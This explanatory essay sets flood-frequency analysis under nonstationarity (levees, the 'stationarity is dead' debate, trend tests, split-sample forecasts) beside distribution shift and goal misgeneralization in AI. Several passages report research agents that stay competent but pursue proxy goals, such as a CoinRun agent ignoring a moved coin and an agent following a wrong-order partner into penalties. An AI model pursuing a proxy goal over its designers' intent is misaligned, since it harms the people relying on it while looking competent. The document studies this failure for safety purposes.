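# How engineers design for changing conditions, and what it implies for goal misgeneralization in AI

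## What do nonstationarity and goal misgeneralization mean?

A random process is nonstationary if its probability distribution changes over time. A river's floods are nonstationary if, for example, large ones are more likely now than they were eighty years ago. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Hydrologists and civil engineers deal with nonstationarity, and AI safety researchers study goal misgeneralization. Their vocabularies have little in common, but in both cases people build something from a record of past conditions and then depend on it in conditions the record may not represent.

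A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land behind it. Under a federal rule reproduced in the National Academies' *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013), the US Federal Emergency Management Agency recognises a riverside levee only if it rises at least three feet above the water level of the "base flood", which is the level the river has a 1% chance of reaching or passing in any given year. To estimate that level, engineers collect the highest flow of each year from a streamgage (a station that records the river's height and flow), fit a curve to those peaks, and read the 1% flow off the curve. For the Cedar River at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the record in the US Geological Survey's leaflet *100-Year Flood* (2010) runs from 1903 to 2008. Engineers would set the height of a levee there using about a century of floods, and the levee would then have to stand for decades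 more.

The other case is a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play it. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels varied a good deal, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

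### Stationary and nonstationary processes

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each value, or range of values, that an uncertain quantity might take, such as a river's highest flow of the year. A random process is a sequence of such quantities over time, such as the river's annual peaks. The process is stationary if the distribution stays the same, even though the peaks vary from year to year. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes stationary peaks as fluctuating inside a fixed envelope, with no shift in their mean, their variance (how widely they spread) or the shape of the distribution. In a nonstationary process, the distribution changes over time. Its mean might climb steadily or jump to a new level, or its spread might widen while the mean stays the same.

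US federal agencies use a manual known as Bulletin 17C, *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018). It recommends the log-Pearson Type III family of curves for annual peak flows. Three numbers determine the curve: the mean, standard deviation and skewness (lopsidedness) of the logarithms of the peaks. A longer record generally gives better estimates of all three if the process is stationary, but otherwise it may mix recent floods with floods from conditions that no longer exist.

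A flood estimate has some error even if the river isn't changing. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS estimates the 1% flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,600 to 56,400. That interval corresponds to river heights of 20.6 to 22.85 feet, so three extra feet of levee would cover the error. But the interval measures only the error from having a limited sample of a fixed distribution, and doesn't include any change in the distribution itself.

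An estimate can change because there is more data or because the conditions themselves have changed, and the two are easy to confuse. At Cedar Rapids, the 1% flood calculated from the first 20 years of record is quite different from the one calculated from all the data to 2008, but a short record is enough to explain the difference. The floods themselves changed on the Green River in Washington State, where flood-control dams made them smaller, and on Boneyard Creek in Urbana, Illinois, where urban development made them larger. Development generally affects small floods much more than large ones, according to USGS's *Floods*, because in a large flood the soil is already saturated and sheds rain much as pavement does. Development can therefore change the shape of the flood distribution as well as shift it. Bulletin 17C's procedures exclude basins where dams, development or other nonstationarities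 have altered the floods appreciably.

A trend in the record is not enough to diagnose nonstationarity. England and colleagues caution that stationarity is a property of the underlying process, not of the observed data, and that a stationary process can produce trends lasting decades or centuries. One cause is persistence, the tendency of wet or dry years to cluster over long periods. Fifty years of rising flood peaks may mean that the distribution has changed, or only that the river is in a long wet spell. Hydrologists still debate this ambiguity, and some, as Slater and colleagues recount, have proclaimed the "death" of stationarity.

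### What a "100-year flood" is

The annual exceedance probability of a flood is the chance that the river will equal or exceed it in any one year. Its return period, or recurrence interval, is one divided by that probability, so a 1% flood has a return period of 100 years and a 0.2% flood has a return period of 500 years. In the 1960s, the US government chose the 1% flood as the basis for its National Flood Insurance Program, judging it a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

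The phrase "100-year flood" misleads people because a return period is a long-run average, not a fixed interval. In 1,000 years of data, USGS would expect about ten such floods, with some gaps of 15 years or less and others of 150 or more. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between floods above the river's 10-year level ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten.

Anyone buying a house or building a levee cares about decades more than about single years. Write p for the annual exceedance probability and n for the number of years. The chance of getting through one year without the flood is 1 − p. If the years are independent and p is the same in each, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one flood is whatever remains:

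1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one 1% flood during a 30-year mortgage is about 26%, because the chance of 30 years without one is 0.99 to the power 30, or about 0.74. England and colleagues give 22% for 25 years, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100, so a century has a better than one-in-three chance of passing without a "100-year flood".

Their formula requires an accurate frequency curve and independence between years. It also assumes stationarity, because it uses the same p for every year. Suppose, hypothetically, that the annual chance of a flood rises evenly from 1% in the first year to 2% in the thirtieth. The chance of avoiding a flood throughout is then the product of thirty different annual chances, and the probability of at least one flood is about 36%. The stationary formula would understate a homeowner's risk by ten percentage points. The "100-year flood" would also no longer be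 a fixed water level, since the level with a 1% chance this year would have a larger chance next year.

### How training and use can differ

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its developers trained it on and how often each occurred. Deployment is the use of the system after training. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of situations in deployment.

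When the shift happens over time, the mathematics is close to the hydrologists'. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, consider a stream of inputs X with correct labels y, where the pair at each time t comes from a distribution p_t(X, y). Concept drift, which is another name for nonstationarity, has occurred if that distribution differs between two times. A monitor can detect drift without labels if only the inputs have changed, but it typically needs new labels if the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

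Drifts also differ in how quickly they happen. In an abrupt drift, the distribution changes at once, as the distribution of a river's flow might when a new dam begins to hold back water. In an incremental drift, it changes continuously, as it might when developers slowly pave over a catchment. Cerqueira and colleagues reserve the word "gradual" for a transition in which old and new conditions coexist and a growing share of cases comes from the new. In ordinary speech, people would call both of these slower kinds gradual, and both may leave time to respond that an abrupt change does not.

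A distribution can also shift when cases that were rare in training become common in use, even if no new kind of situation appears. Researchers call this subpopulation shift, which *Change is Hard* (2023) characterises as a change in the proportions of some subgroups between training and deployment. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a severe example with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. Two groups each supplied 45% of the training data, and two others each supplied 5%. Each group supplied 25% of the test data, and nothing within any group had changed. Mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

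Part of the reason is that the model predicts by weighing labelled examples from the training data. For a typical member of a large group, 97% of the weight fell on examples from its own group. For a typical member of a small group, only 23% did, so the prediction relied mostly on examples from other groups. This problem would barely affect an average score over the training data, where small groups make up a tenth of the cases, but they make up half of the cases in the test.

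Rivers also have such mixtures. In California's Sierra Nevada, winter rain causes most peak flows at lower elevations, while spring snowmelt or rain falling on snow usually causes them higher up. Hydrologists there have studied rain floods and snowmelt floods separately. If rain floods became frequent at a site where they had been rare, the record would contain examples of every type of flood, but odds estimated from it would be wrong.

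### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

A system has a capability failure when it loses its competence in new conditions, and goal misgeneralization when it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. After the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, as if its goal were to get to the right-hand end. If it had blundered into enemies or got stuck, that would have been a capability failure. Getting to the right-hand end was a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not everywhere. As long as the coin lay at the end, both goals earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended one.

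*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity, which means that two goals may be indistinguishable from behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour outside it. Even partial ambiguity can cause trouble. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define distinguishing situations as those in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a clearly worse result than pursuing the intended goal, such as a CoinRun level with the coin far from the end. They write α for the share of such situations in training and β for the share in deployment, and worry most about an α close to zero with a β close to one. Rare situations again become common, but here they are the ones that could have distinguished the two goals. With α at 1%, an agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses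 reward in at most one training situation in a hundred, and ordinary training may not correct it.

A single agent can show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, its partner was a bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It finished well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. Researchers tend to regard goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure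 because a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing.

Shah and colleagues say a system has a "goal" if its behaviour fits the description of performing some task well. The system need not represent the task internally or want to do it. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether the behaviour is more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal than if it is running a fixed routine that optimises nothing. If so, and the reward is low, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. This requirement seems useful, because without it an agent that had only lost the ability to recognise a coin away from a wall could count as pursuing the wrong goal.

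### Designing from an unrepresentative record

A levee engineer who had reliable flood odds for each of the next fifty years could calculate much as before, using a different p for each year, but often nobody has such odds. Deep uncertainty is a state in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The 26% chance of a flood during a mortgage is ordinary risk, because the model and the value of p are settled and only the outcome is unknown. Hydrologists face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree whether an upward trend in the record reflects a wet spell or a changed climate. An AI developer plausibly faces it too when they cannot list the situations in which people will use a system or say how often each will arise.

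England and colleagues assume that the annual peaks in a river's record are a representative sample of its future floods. According to Cerqueira and colleagues, machine learning models typically rely on a similar assumption, that the data they are used on follow the same distribution as the training data. Both fields face the problem of how to design something when that assumption may be false and nobody can say with confidence what should replace it.

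## Is the assumption of stationarity dead?

In 2008 seven water and climate scientists announced in *Science* that stationarity was dead, and that planners should stop assuming it by default. The phrase spread into ecology and environmental law, and drew objections from other hydrologists. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) replied on behalf of the original group in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*. Part of the dispute was about wording, but the two sides also disagree about whether engineers should design for a change that physical theory predicts but river records do not yet show.

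### The case against assuming stationarity

The 2008 argument began with how planners size dams and levees. They assumed each quantity, such as a river's annual flood peak, followed a fixed probability distribution, which they estimated from the measured record. They knew these estimates were rough, but expected more data and better statistics to improve them. They also knew that dams, drainage and paving alter rivers, and had methods to correct for known works. They generally assumed natural changes in climate were small enough to ignore.

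The seven authors argued that warming undermines this approach because it changes the means and extremes of rainfall, evaporation and river flow. Warmer air holds and carries more water vapour, which increases rainfall, and possibly flood risk, where the prevailing vapour flows converge. Melting glaciers add water for a time, but shrinking ice and snowpack store less water from one season to the next. The subtropical dry zone also appears to be expanding towards the poles, which reduces runoff in some regions.

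Hydrologists once had sensible reasons to keep assuming stationarity. No one had shown that rivers had left their natural range, and few people found climate projections credible. Engineers also allowed for large errors in estimates from short records, which gave some protection against a small change in climate. In 2008, "Stationarity Is Dead" argued that these reasons no longer outweighed the evidence. Climate models could by then reproduce the worldwide pattern of past trends in annual streamflow, and natural variability alone was unlikely to have produced that pattern. The models also projected changes in runoff large enough to push rivers outside their historical range within the lifetime of a dam begun at the time. Most of this evidence concerned average flows, and the paper acknowledged that attempts to detect a recent change in the global frequency of floods had been inconclusive.

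In place of stationarity, they proposed keeping the planners' framework of weighing costs against risks, but with probability distributions that change over time. Hydrologists would estimate these from river records, evidence of ancient floods and droughts, and the projections of several climate models. Another proposal was to leave streamgages where they were. Hydrologists had periodically moved them to sample more places, which makes sense if each river's behaviour is fairly constant, but tracking a changing river requires an unbroken record.

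### Whether a river can be nonstationary

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari argue in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* that "stationary" and "nonstationary" describe the random process a hydrologist uses to model a river, not the river itself. Since a stationary process can also produce change, a change in the river does not by itself call for a nonstationary model.

They explain this by splitting the modelled quantity x at time t into two parts:

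x(t) = d(t) + v(t)

Here v is a stationary random component. For a river, d could be the level around which the annual peaks scatter, and v the scatter. If d is constant, x is stationary. If d is a known function of time, the mean of x, which is d(t) plus the mean of v, changes over time, so x is nonstationary. But if d changes in a way that nobody can predict, the modeller has to treat it as a random process too. If that process is stationary, so is x, "even though many would regard it as nonstationary". Koutsoyiannis and Montanari conclude that a hydrologist may invoke nonstationarity only if the change is predictable in deterministic terms.

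The choice affects how much uncertainty an engineer designs for. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, consider a simple case where d and v vary independently from year to year. The standard deviation of x is then the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. If, hypothetically, v had a standard deviation of 30 and d had one of 40, x would have one of 50. An engineer who knew d exactly would only need to plan for a standard deviation of 30, but one who wrongly believed they knew it would underestimate the risk by planning for 30 instead of 50.

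Pat Foley of the US Army Corps of Engineers described a related difficulty in planning flood protection for Fargo and Moorhead on the Red River of the North (*Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management*, edited by Olsen, Kiang and Waskom, 2010). On expert advice, the Corps split the river's record into a dry period up to 1941 and a wet period afterwards. The average flood was larger in the wet period than in the whole record, but floods varied much less in size, and the estimated 500-year flood fell from 80,000 cubic feet per second to 67,000. Foley was uneasy about telling a city in a wet period that it could build lower levees.

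Koutsoyiannis and Montanari set two conditions for claiming nonstationarity. The hydrologist must derive the function d by reasoning from causes, not by fitting a curve to the record, and must then check it against data not used to build the model. A planned dam can justify a nonstationary model, and so can urban growth if there are figures for how the city spread. *Flood frequency analysis for nonstationary annual peak records* (Villarini, Smith and colleagues, 2009) estimates that as one basin urbanized, the return period of a flood of a given size fell from more than 5,000 years in 1957 to about 8 years in 2007. Even when the cause is known, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would often prefer to adjust the old data and fit a stationary model to the result. For example, a hydrologist could calculate what past flows would have been with today's dam in place.

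### Persistence mistaken for trend

A separate objection is statistical. In 1951 the hydrologist Harold Hurst described how the Nile's flows stray from their average for long periods, a pattern called long-term persistence. With short-term persistence, the ordinary tendency of one wet year to follow another, the correlation between two years falls exponentially as the gap between them grows, so distant years are practically unrelated. With long-term persistence, the correlation falls much more slowly, as a power of the gap.

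Koutsoyiannis and Montanari show how such a process can mislead an analyst. They simulate 1,000 values and treat the first 150 as the known past. The series has a large rise at time 70 and a smaller drop at time 120. An analyst following common statistical practice would fit a separate distribution to each of the three periods, although a stationary process generated the whole series.

Analysts usually look for trends with a significance test. They calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a slope at least as steep as the observed one if there were no trend. By convention, they declare a trend if the p-value is below 5%. They make a type I error, or false alarm, if they declare a trend that doesn't exist, and a type II error, or miss, if they fail to detect a real one. The 5% threshold limits false alarms to one in twenty records without a trend, but only if the analysts have correctly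 described how such records behave.

In *Nature's style*, Cohn and Lins (2005) measured what happens when the description is wrong. They simulated series with no trend, from 100 to 2,000 values long, varied the strength of the long-term persistence, and applied four trend tests at the 5% level. The most common test fits a straight line and assumes the years are independent. With persistence well within the range observed in nature, it produced false alarms about half the time. A test that allowed for short-term persistence did better, but its false alarm rate still reached about 25% at the strongest persistence they tried. Longer records made little difference. Only a test they had adjusted for long-term persistence came close to the intended 5%.

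They then applied several tests to the average temperature of the northern hemisphere from 1856 to the early 2000s. The tests gave similar estimates of the warming but extremely different p-values.

| Assumption about the years apart from any trend | Estimated warming per century | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.45 °C | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Short-term persistence | 0.47 °C | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Long-term persistence, adjusted test | 0.50 °C | 0.009 |
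| Long-term and short-term persistence | 0.45 °C | 0.07 |

Cohn and Lins said there was overwhelming evidence that the planet had warmed, but they thought natural dynamics might explain the warming. These tests use only the temperature series and leave out the physics of greenhouse gases, which is an independent reason to expect warming. The example is good evidence that statistical significance depends on assumptions about persistence, but much weaker evidence about what caused the trend.

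The strength of long-term persistence in rivers is also uncertain. Cohn and Lins took their range partly from US streamflow records, but those records are so short that models with only short-term persistence can also explain them. If long-term persistence is strong, a record holds much less information than its length suggests. In the proceedings edited by Olsen and colleagues, Lins and Cohn cite a calculation that 1,700 observations from one such process were equivalent to only three independent ones.

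Tests that allow for persistence do not fully solve the problem. Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, tested two artificial series presented as a century of annual flows for two rivers, both with an apparent jump around 1974. Every test they tried, including versions that allow for persistence, indicated a change in both. Only one series did contain a jump; the other was a stretch of 100 values from a stationary, persistent series of 2,000. Such stretches are easy to find by eye in a persistent series, so the example doesn't measure how often the tests fail. It is still a fair warning, since hydrologists may well choose to study a river because its record appears to have changed.

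Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announcement premature because any trend could be part of a longer oscillation, and because water systems have enough slack to operate reliably under extreme stress, at least for fairly short periods. In *Note on the Assumption of Hydrologic Stationarity*, Matalas suggested estimating the expected economic regret from assuming stationarity before abandoning the assumption. Regret is the difference between how well a choice performs in a given future and how well the best choice for that future would perform. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, argued that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one when it is unclear how well the sophisticated model matches reality.

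### What flood records show

If warming had already changed floods a great deal, the longest records might show it. *On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States* (Villarini, Serinaldi and colleagues, 2009) examines 50 stations with at least 100 years of data for gradual trends and abrupt changes. People had altered land use in all of the basins and built reservoirs in many. The researchers still concluded that it is easier to announce the end of stationarity in flood peaks than to prove it from such data.

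When US flood records change, they often change abruptly. In Villarini's study of 196 Midwestern stations, which Olsen and colleagues include, 40% had an abrupt change in their mean, while only a limited number had a significant gradual trend. Villarini attributed the abrupt changes largely to dams, farming practices and land use, but did not rule out a shift in rainfall. Records from around the world are also mixed. In an analysis of annual maximum flows in 195 long river records from the Global Runoff Data Centre (GRDC), 27 had a significant increase, 31 had a significant decrease, and 137 had no significant change.

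*A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (Hirsch, 2011) likewise found strong regional clusters of rising floods in the United States and a strong cluster of falling ones. Hirsch co-wrote the 2008 article, but some of the best illustrations of the critics' point come from his own talk at the workshop. On the Red River at Grand Forks, annual peaks from 1925 onwards rise by 20% per decade, which looks like an effect of greenhouse gases. But the record begins in 1882, and over the full record the rise is only 8% per decade, because there were large floods in the nineteenth century too.

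Hirsch's other example is the Gila River in Arizona. From the record for 1921 to 1960, he estimated a 100-year flood of 1,000 cubic metres per second. The river then exceeded that level eight times in less than fifty years, when the expected number was about 0.5. Adding just seven earlier years, 1914 to 1920, raises the estimate to about 2,500 cubic metres per second, which the river exceeded only twice after 1960. Without those seven years, an engineer could easily have concluded that the climate had changed.

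Mixed trends are not strong evidence against an effect of warming, since "Stationarity Is Dead" (2008) predicted that some regions would gain water and others would lose it. But they make it hard to defend a general rule that floods are growing. Hirsch also points out that statistical methods and climate models both give better information about average flows than about extremes, though water managers most need to know about floods and droughts.

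### What the 2015 reply concedes

Milly and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They agree that a nonstationary model still contains a stationary random part, like the v of Koutsoyiannis and Montanari. Their phrase "stationarity is dead" meant that quantities such as annual streamflow no longer have a fixed distribution, not that hydrologists should discard the concept. On this point the two sides differ only in wording.

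Milly and colleagues also agree that long-term persistence can look like a trend, and that it would be very hard to identify the effects of warming from river records alone. They grant that nonstationary models have more parameters, which makes their estimates less precise. Because climate models disagree widely and share biases, they treat the models' projections as samples of possible futures, not as predictions. They warn that abandoning accepted methods for speculative ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failures. They say that nobody has yet found the successor to stationarity that they called for in 2008.

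Lins and Cohn suggest keeping a stationary model but allowing for more uncertainty about the future, as do Koutsoyiannis and Montanari. Milly and colleagues reply that if the spread is wider in future than it was in the past, the distribution has changed, which is what nonstationarity means. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari could perhaps respond that the spread was always that wide and the record was too short to reveal it. Lins and Cohn can't give that response, since they would add the uncertainty specifically because of human influence on the climate.

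### Designing for a trend the record cannot show

The reply's main argument concerns type II errors, in which a test misses a real trend. Persistence makes false alarms easy, and a test that guards against them may miss a real trend amid natural variation. This matters more because there is reason to expect a trend, since thermodynamics implies that warming is changing the water cycle. The effect is growing, so even if it is too small to detect today, it may not be negligible over the decades for which a dam or levee has to work. Failing to find a significant trend is weak evidence of safety if the test would probably have missed one. AI developers arguably face an extreme version of this problem. If no situation in training distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy, a system's good behaviour there is no evidence that it hasn't learned the proxy.

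Whether a miss costs more than a false alarm depends on the project. A town wastes some money if it raises its levee for a trend that never comes, but it may flood if it ignores a real one. Suppose the loss from ignoring a real trend is ten times the cost of building for an imaginary one, and let q be the probability that the trend is real. Building for the trend has the lower expected cost if 10q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above 1/11 (about 9%). So it could make sense to build for a trend that is probably imaginary. A 5% significance test doesn't settle whether to build, because it ignores the cost of either error and its p-value is not the probability that the trend is imaginary. If the parties can't agree on q, they need a way of planning without probabilities, such as robust decision making.

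Montanari and Koutsoyiannis want models to have a physical basis as well as a basis in the record, and would accept a nonstationary model if its projections were reliable. But they argue that unreliable projections make design estimates less precise and more biased, so engineers may well do better with a stationary model. Koutsoyiannis (2011), in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, gives the water supply of Athens as an example. After a seven-year drought around the start of the 1990s, the city's planners adopted a stationary model with long-term persistence. By Koutsoyiannis's account, projecting the trend would have given absurd results, and an approach based on climate models substantially underestimated the uncertainty and risk.

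Milly and colleagues reply that reliability is a matter of degree. No model is perfectly reliable even for the effects of urbanisation, and a model's weakness is no reason for planners to ignore the process it represents. They admit that climate change is a harder case than a dam or a growing city. Hydrologists can use rivers that already have dams to check their methods for predicting a dam's effects, but they have no other planet on which to check their predictions about global warming.

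The remaining dispute is therefore about Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's second condition, that a hydrologist must confirm a predicted change with data not used to build the model. For warming and floods, theory gives a reason to expect change, but the confirmation may come only after the levee has to be built. Milly and colleagues would let theory influence the design before then, with an allowance for its errors. Their critics would generally keep the stationary estimate and widen the margin around it. Both approaches might lead to a higher levee. The difference matters when an engineer must choose between storing more water and releasing it, because a trend moves the best estimate in one direction, while a wider margin allows for surprises in either. Hydrologists can partly test which approach works better by fitting flood models to the early part of a record and checking them against the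 rest.

Theory also supports some departures from the record better than others. A 2009 review of climate models for water utilities, which Hirsch summarised in the workshop talk, rated the models' reliability as medium to high for shifts in the seasonal timing of flow in snowy regions, medium to low for seasonal floods, and very low for flash floods. On those ratings, the manager of a reservoir fed by snowmelt had good reason to plan for an earlier spring melt, but an engineer designing a culvert for flash floods had little to rely on except the record and a safety margin.

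## Does projecting a trend beat assuming no change?

Assuming no change generally predicted past floods in the United States better than projecting a trend. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (Luke et al., 2017) tested this by fitting models to the first half of each of 1,250 records of annual flood peaks and checking the predictions against the second half. The exception was rivers where something, such as construction, had physically altered the catchment during the first half. For those rivers, it was much better to estimate what floods had become by the end of that half and assume no further change.

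### Three predictions from half a record

Hydrologists call this a split-sample test. They need it because a good fit to past floods is poor evidence that a model can forecast. A model with a trend can always fit the record at least as well as the same model without one, because the trend can be set to zero. Any improvement in fit may come only from matching chance features of the record, such as a cluster of wet years, that won't continue.

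Throughout, Luke and colleagues used the log-Pearson Type III curve, which US federal agencies recommend. They estimated its parameters by Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values with a probability for each instead of a single best fit. They then made three predictions for the second half of each record.

Suppose a record runs from 1921 to 2020, and the average annual peak rose steadily from 800 to 1,000 cubic metres per second over the first fifty years. A stationary model would predict an average of 900 for the second fifty, because it treats all the early years alike. An extrapolated trend would rise from 1,000 to 1,200 by 2020. A frozen trend would take the fitted trend's value at the end of the first fifty years, 1,000, and predict that the average stays there. Luke and colleagues call this last method an updated stationary model.

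They found that the extrapolated trend was rarely the best of the three. They recommend the frozen trend for estimating current flood risk in catchments that have physically changed. The paper's subtitle refers to an "updated stationarity thesis".

This is direct evidence about forecasting, which the trend tests in the dispute over stationarity did not provide. But the result is for 1,250 rivers taken together, so extrapolation may still have worked best on some of them. The methods could also rank differently if warming begins to change floods faster than it did during these records. And none of the three methods could have predicted the effect of a dam built in the second half of a record.

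### Why a real trend can be worth ignoring

The stationary model might win because most rivers have no trend. It can also win when there is a trend, because the analyst has to estimate the trend from the same short record, as Serinaldi and Kilsby argue in *Stationarity is undead* (2015). A nonstationary model's extra complexity adds uncertainty to the ordinary error from a limited sample, and together these may cancel out the benefit of modelling the change.

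A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take the logarithms of n annual peaks, and suppose that they scatter independently around their average with standard deviation s. If the analyst assumes a constant average, the standard error of the estimate (its typical error from sampling) is

s × √(1/n)

If the analyst fits a straight line instead, the standard error of the line at a time h years from the middle of the record is

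s × √(1/n + 12h²/(n³ − n))

The second term grows with distance from the middle of the record. With 50 years of data, the standard error of the constant is 0.14s. The standard error of the line is 0.28s at the end of the record, 0.51s at 25 years past the end, and 0.74s at 50 years past the end, which is about five times that of the constant.

The constant has a different fault, which is that it misses any real trend. If the true slope is b per year, the constant is wrong by bh at a time h years from the middle, on top of its sampling error. The expected squared errors are then:

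- constant: s²/n + b²h²
- straight line: s²/n + 12s²h²/(n³ − n)

The first terms are the same and h² cancels from the second, so the line is better only if b is larger than the standard error of the fitted slope, s × √(12/(n³ − n)). If s is 0.5 in natural logarithms, a flood one standard deviation above the typical one is about 65% larger, and the threshold with 50 years of data is about 5% per decade. An analyst would do better on average to ignore a real trend of 4% per decade than to estimate and extrapolate it, even though that trend would make floods about 22% larger after 50 years.

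Freezing the trend is a compromise between these errors. It corrects for the change so far without multiplying the error in the slope by decades of extrapolation. Under the same assumptions, freezing the trend gives the smallest expected squared error for a forecast 25 years past the end of the record when the true trend is between about 3% and 9% per decade. Assuming no change is best below that range, and extrapolating the trend is best above it.

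These thresholds are probably too favourable to extrapolation. The calculation assumes that the trend is a straight line and will continue. It also treats the years as independent, and persistence would make the slope harder to estimate. If a rising record reflects a long wet spell, the analyst projects further increases just when floods may be about to return to normal. Weak trends and temporary ones would both help explain why the stationary model did best overall in the test by Luke and colleagues.

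Serinaldi and Kilsby conclude that when the form of the model is uncertain, engineers should keep stationary models and assess their uncertainty properly, allowing for persistence. The uncertainty assessment is important because the stationary estimate can be the best single guess and still be a poor one. An engineer who adopts the estimate with a narrow margin of error has followed only part of the advice.

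### When the catchment has changed

Ignoring change is much harder to justify when we know what caused it. Suppose a dam starts operating halfway through a 50-year fitting period and halves every flood from then on. If we leave out random scatter and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the peaks, the methods give these estimates of the typical flood, as a share of its size before the dam.

| Method | 25 years after the fitting period | 50 years after |
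|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 71% | 71% |
| Extrapolated trend | 25% | 15% |
| Frozen trend | 42% | 42% |
| Actual floods | 50% | 50% |

The stationary estimate is too high because half of its data predate the dam. The extrapolated trend is far too low because it treats a single drop as a decline that will continue indefinitely. The frozen trend is somewhat too low but much closer than the others. This may be roughly why it did so well on altered catchments, since a dam or drainage scheme often has a large effect that then levels off.

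Using the whole record can therefore bias an estimate if conditions have changed. Blum and colleagues (2019) warn that estimates of low river flows are likely to be inaccurate and biased if the method doesn't account for changing conditions. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but doesn't remove bias. In the dam example, a longer record from before the dam would worsen the estimate that assumes no change.

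An engineer could also drop the years before the dam. Keeping 25 years out of 50 raises the standard error of the average by about 41%, but removes the bias completely if nothing else has changed. This is worth doing if the dam cut floods by as much as half, but not if it changed them by only a few per cent. The engineer could instead keep the earlier flood records and adjust them for the dam, as Koutsoyiannis and Montanari often prefer.

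A spreading city is a harder case, because its effect on floods may still be growing. If a council has approved another twenty years of building, keeping the estimate at today's value would understate future floods. Instead of extrapolating from past floods, the engineer could project the paved area from the council's plans and calculate its effect on runoff. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, similarly accept nonstationary models of a growing city's past floods because figures for the city's growth reduce the uncertainty.

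The split-sample results fit this principle well. Fitting a trend to floods alone adds a parameter but no new information, whereas the date of a dam is information that the flood record doesn't contain. Warming is an intermediate case. Physics gives a reason to expect change, as Milly and colleagues insist, but it doesn't give the size of the change on a particular river nearly as precisely as a dam's operating rules do. Ignoring warming still introduces a bias that grows over the life of the structure. Whether that bias is larger than the error in projecting warming depends on the place and the kind of extreme.

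### Risk over a structure's life

Whichever method an engineer chooses, the result is a probability of flooding for each year of the structure's life: p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on. As with the 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood in n years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

If the annual chance that a river overtops a levee stays at 1%, the chance of at least one flood during the levee's 50-year design life is 39.5%. If the annual chance rises evenly from 1% to 3% over that period, the chance of at least one flood is about 64%. The risk is also higher in the later years, at about 31% for the first 25 years and, if no flood occurs in those, 47% for the next 25.

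A constant annual chance of 2% would also give about 64%, so the total risk depends much more on the average annual chance than on how that chance changes over time. An engineer who gives even odds to the two forecasts, no change and a rise to 3%, should put the 50-year risk at about 52%, midway between 39.5% and 64%. This calculation needs agreed odds for the forecasts, which people facing deep uncertainty do not have.

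A return period is harder to carry over. When the annual chance changes, one divided by this year's probability no longer gives the average wait for a flood. Hydrologists can calculate the expected waiting time instead, which is the average number of years until the first flood above a given level, counting from a stated year:

1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

Each term after the first is the chance that the flood still hasn't come after one year, two years, and so on. With a constant 1% annual chance, the terms add up to 100 years. In the levee example, today's "100-year flood" would come after about 47 years on average if the annual chance stays at 3% after year 50, and after about 44 if it keeps rising at the same rate.

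Expected waiting time is an awkward measure because it depends on probabilities far beyond the life of the structure. If the annual chance of a flood falls fast enough, there is some chance that the flood never comes, and the expected waiting time is infinite. This can be true even for a town with a substantial chance of flooding in the next ten years.

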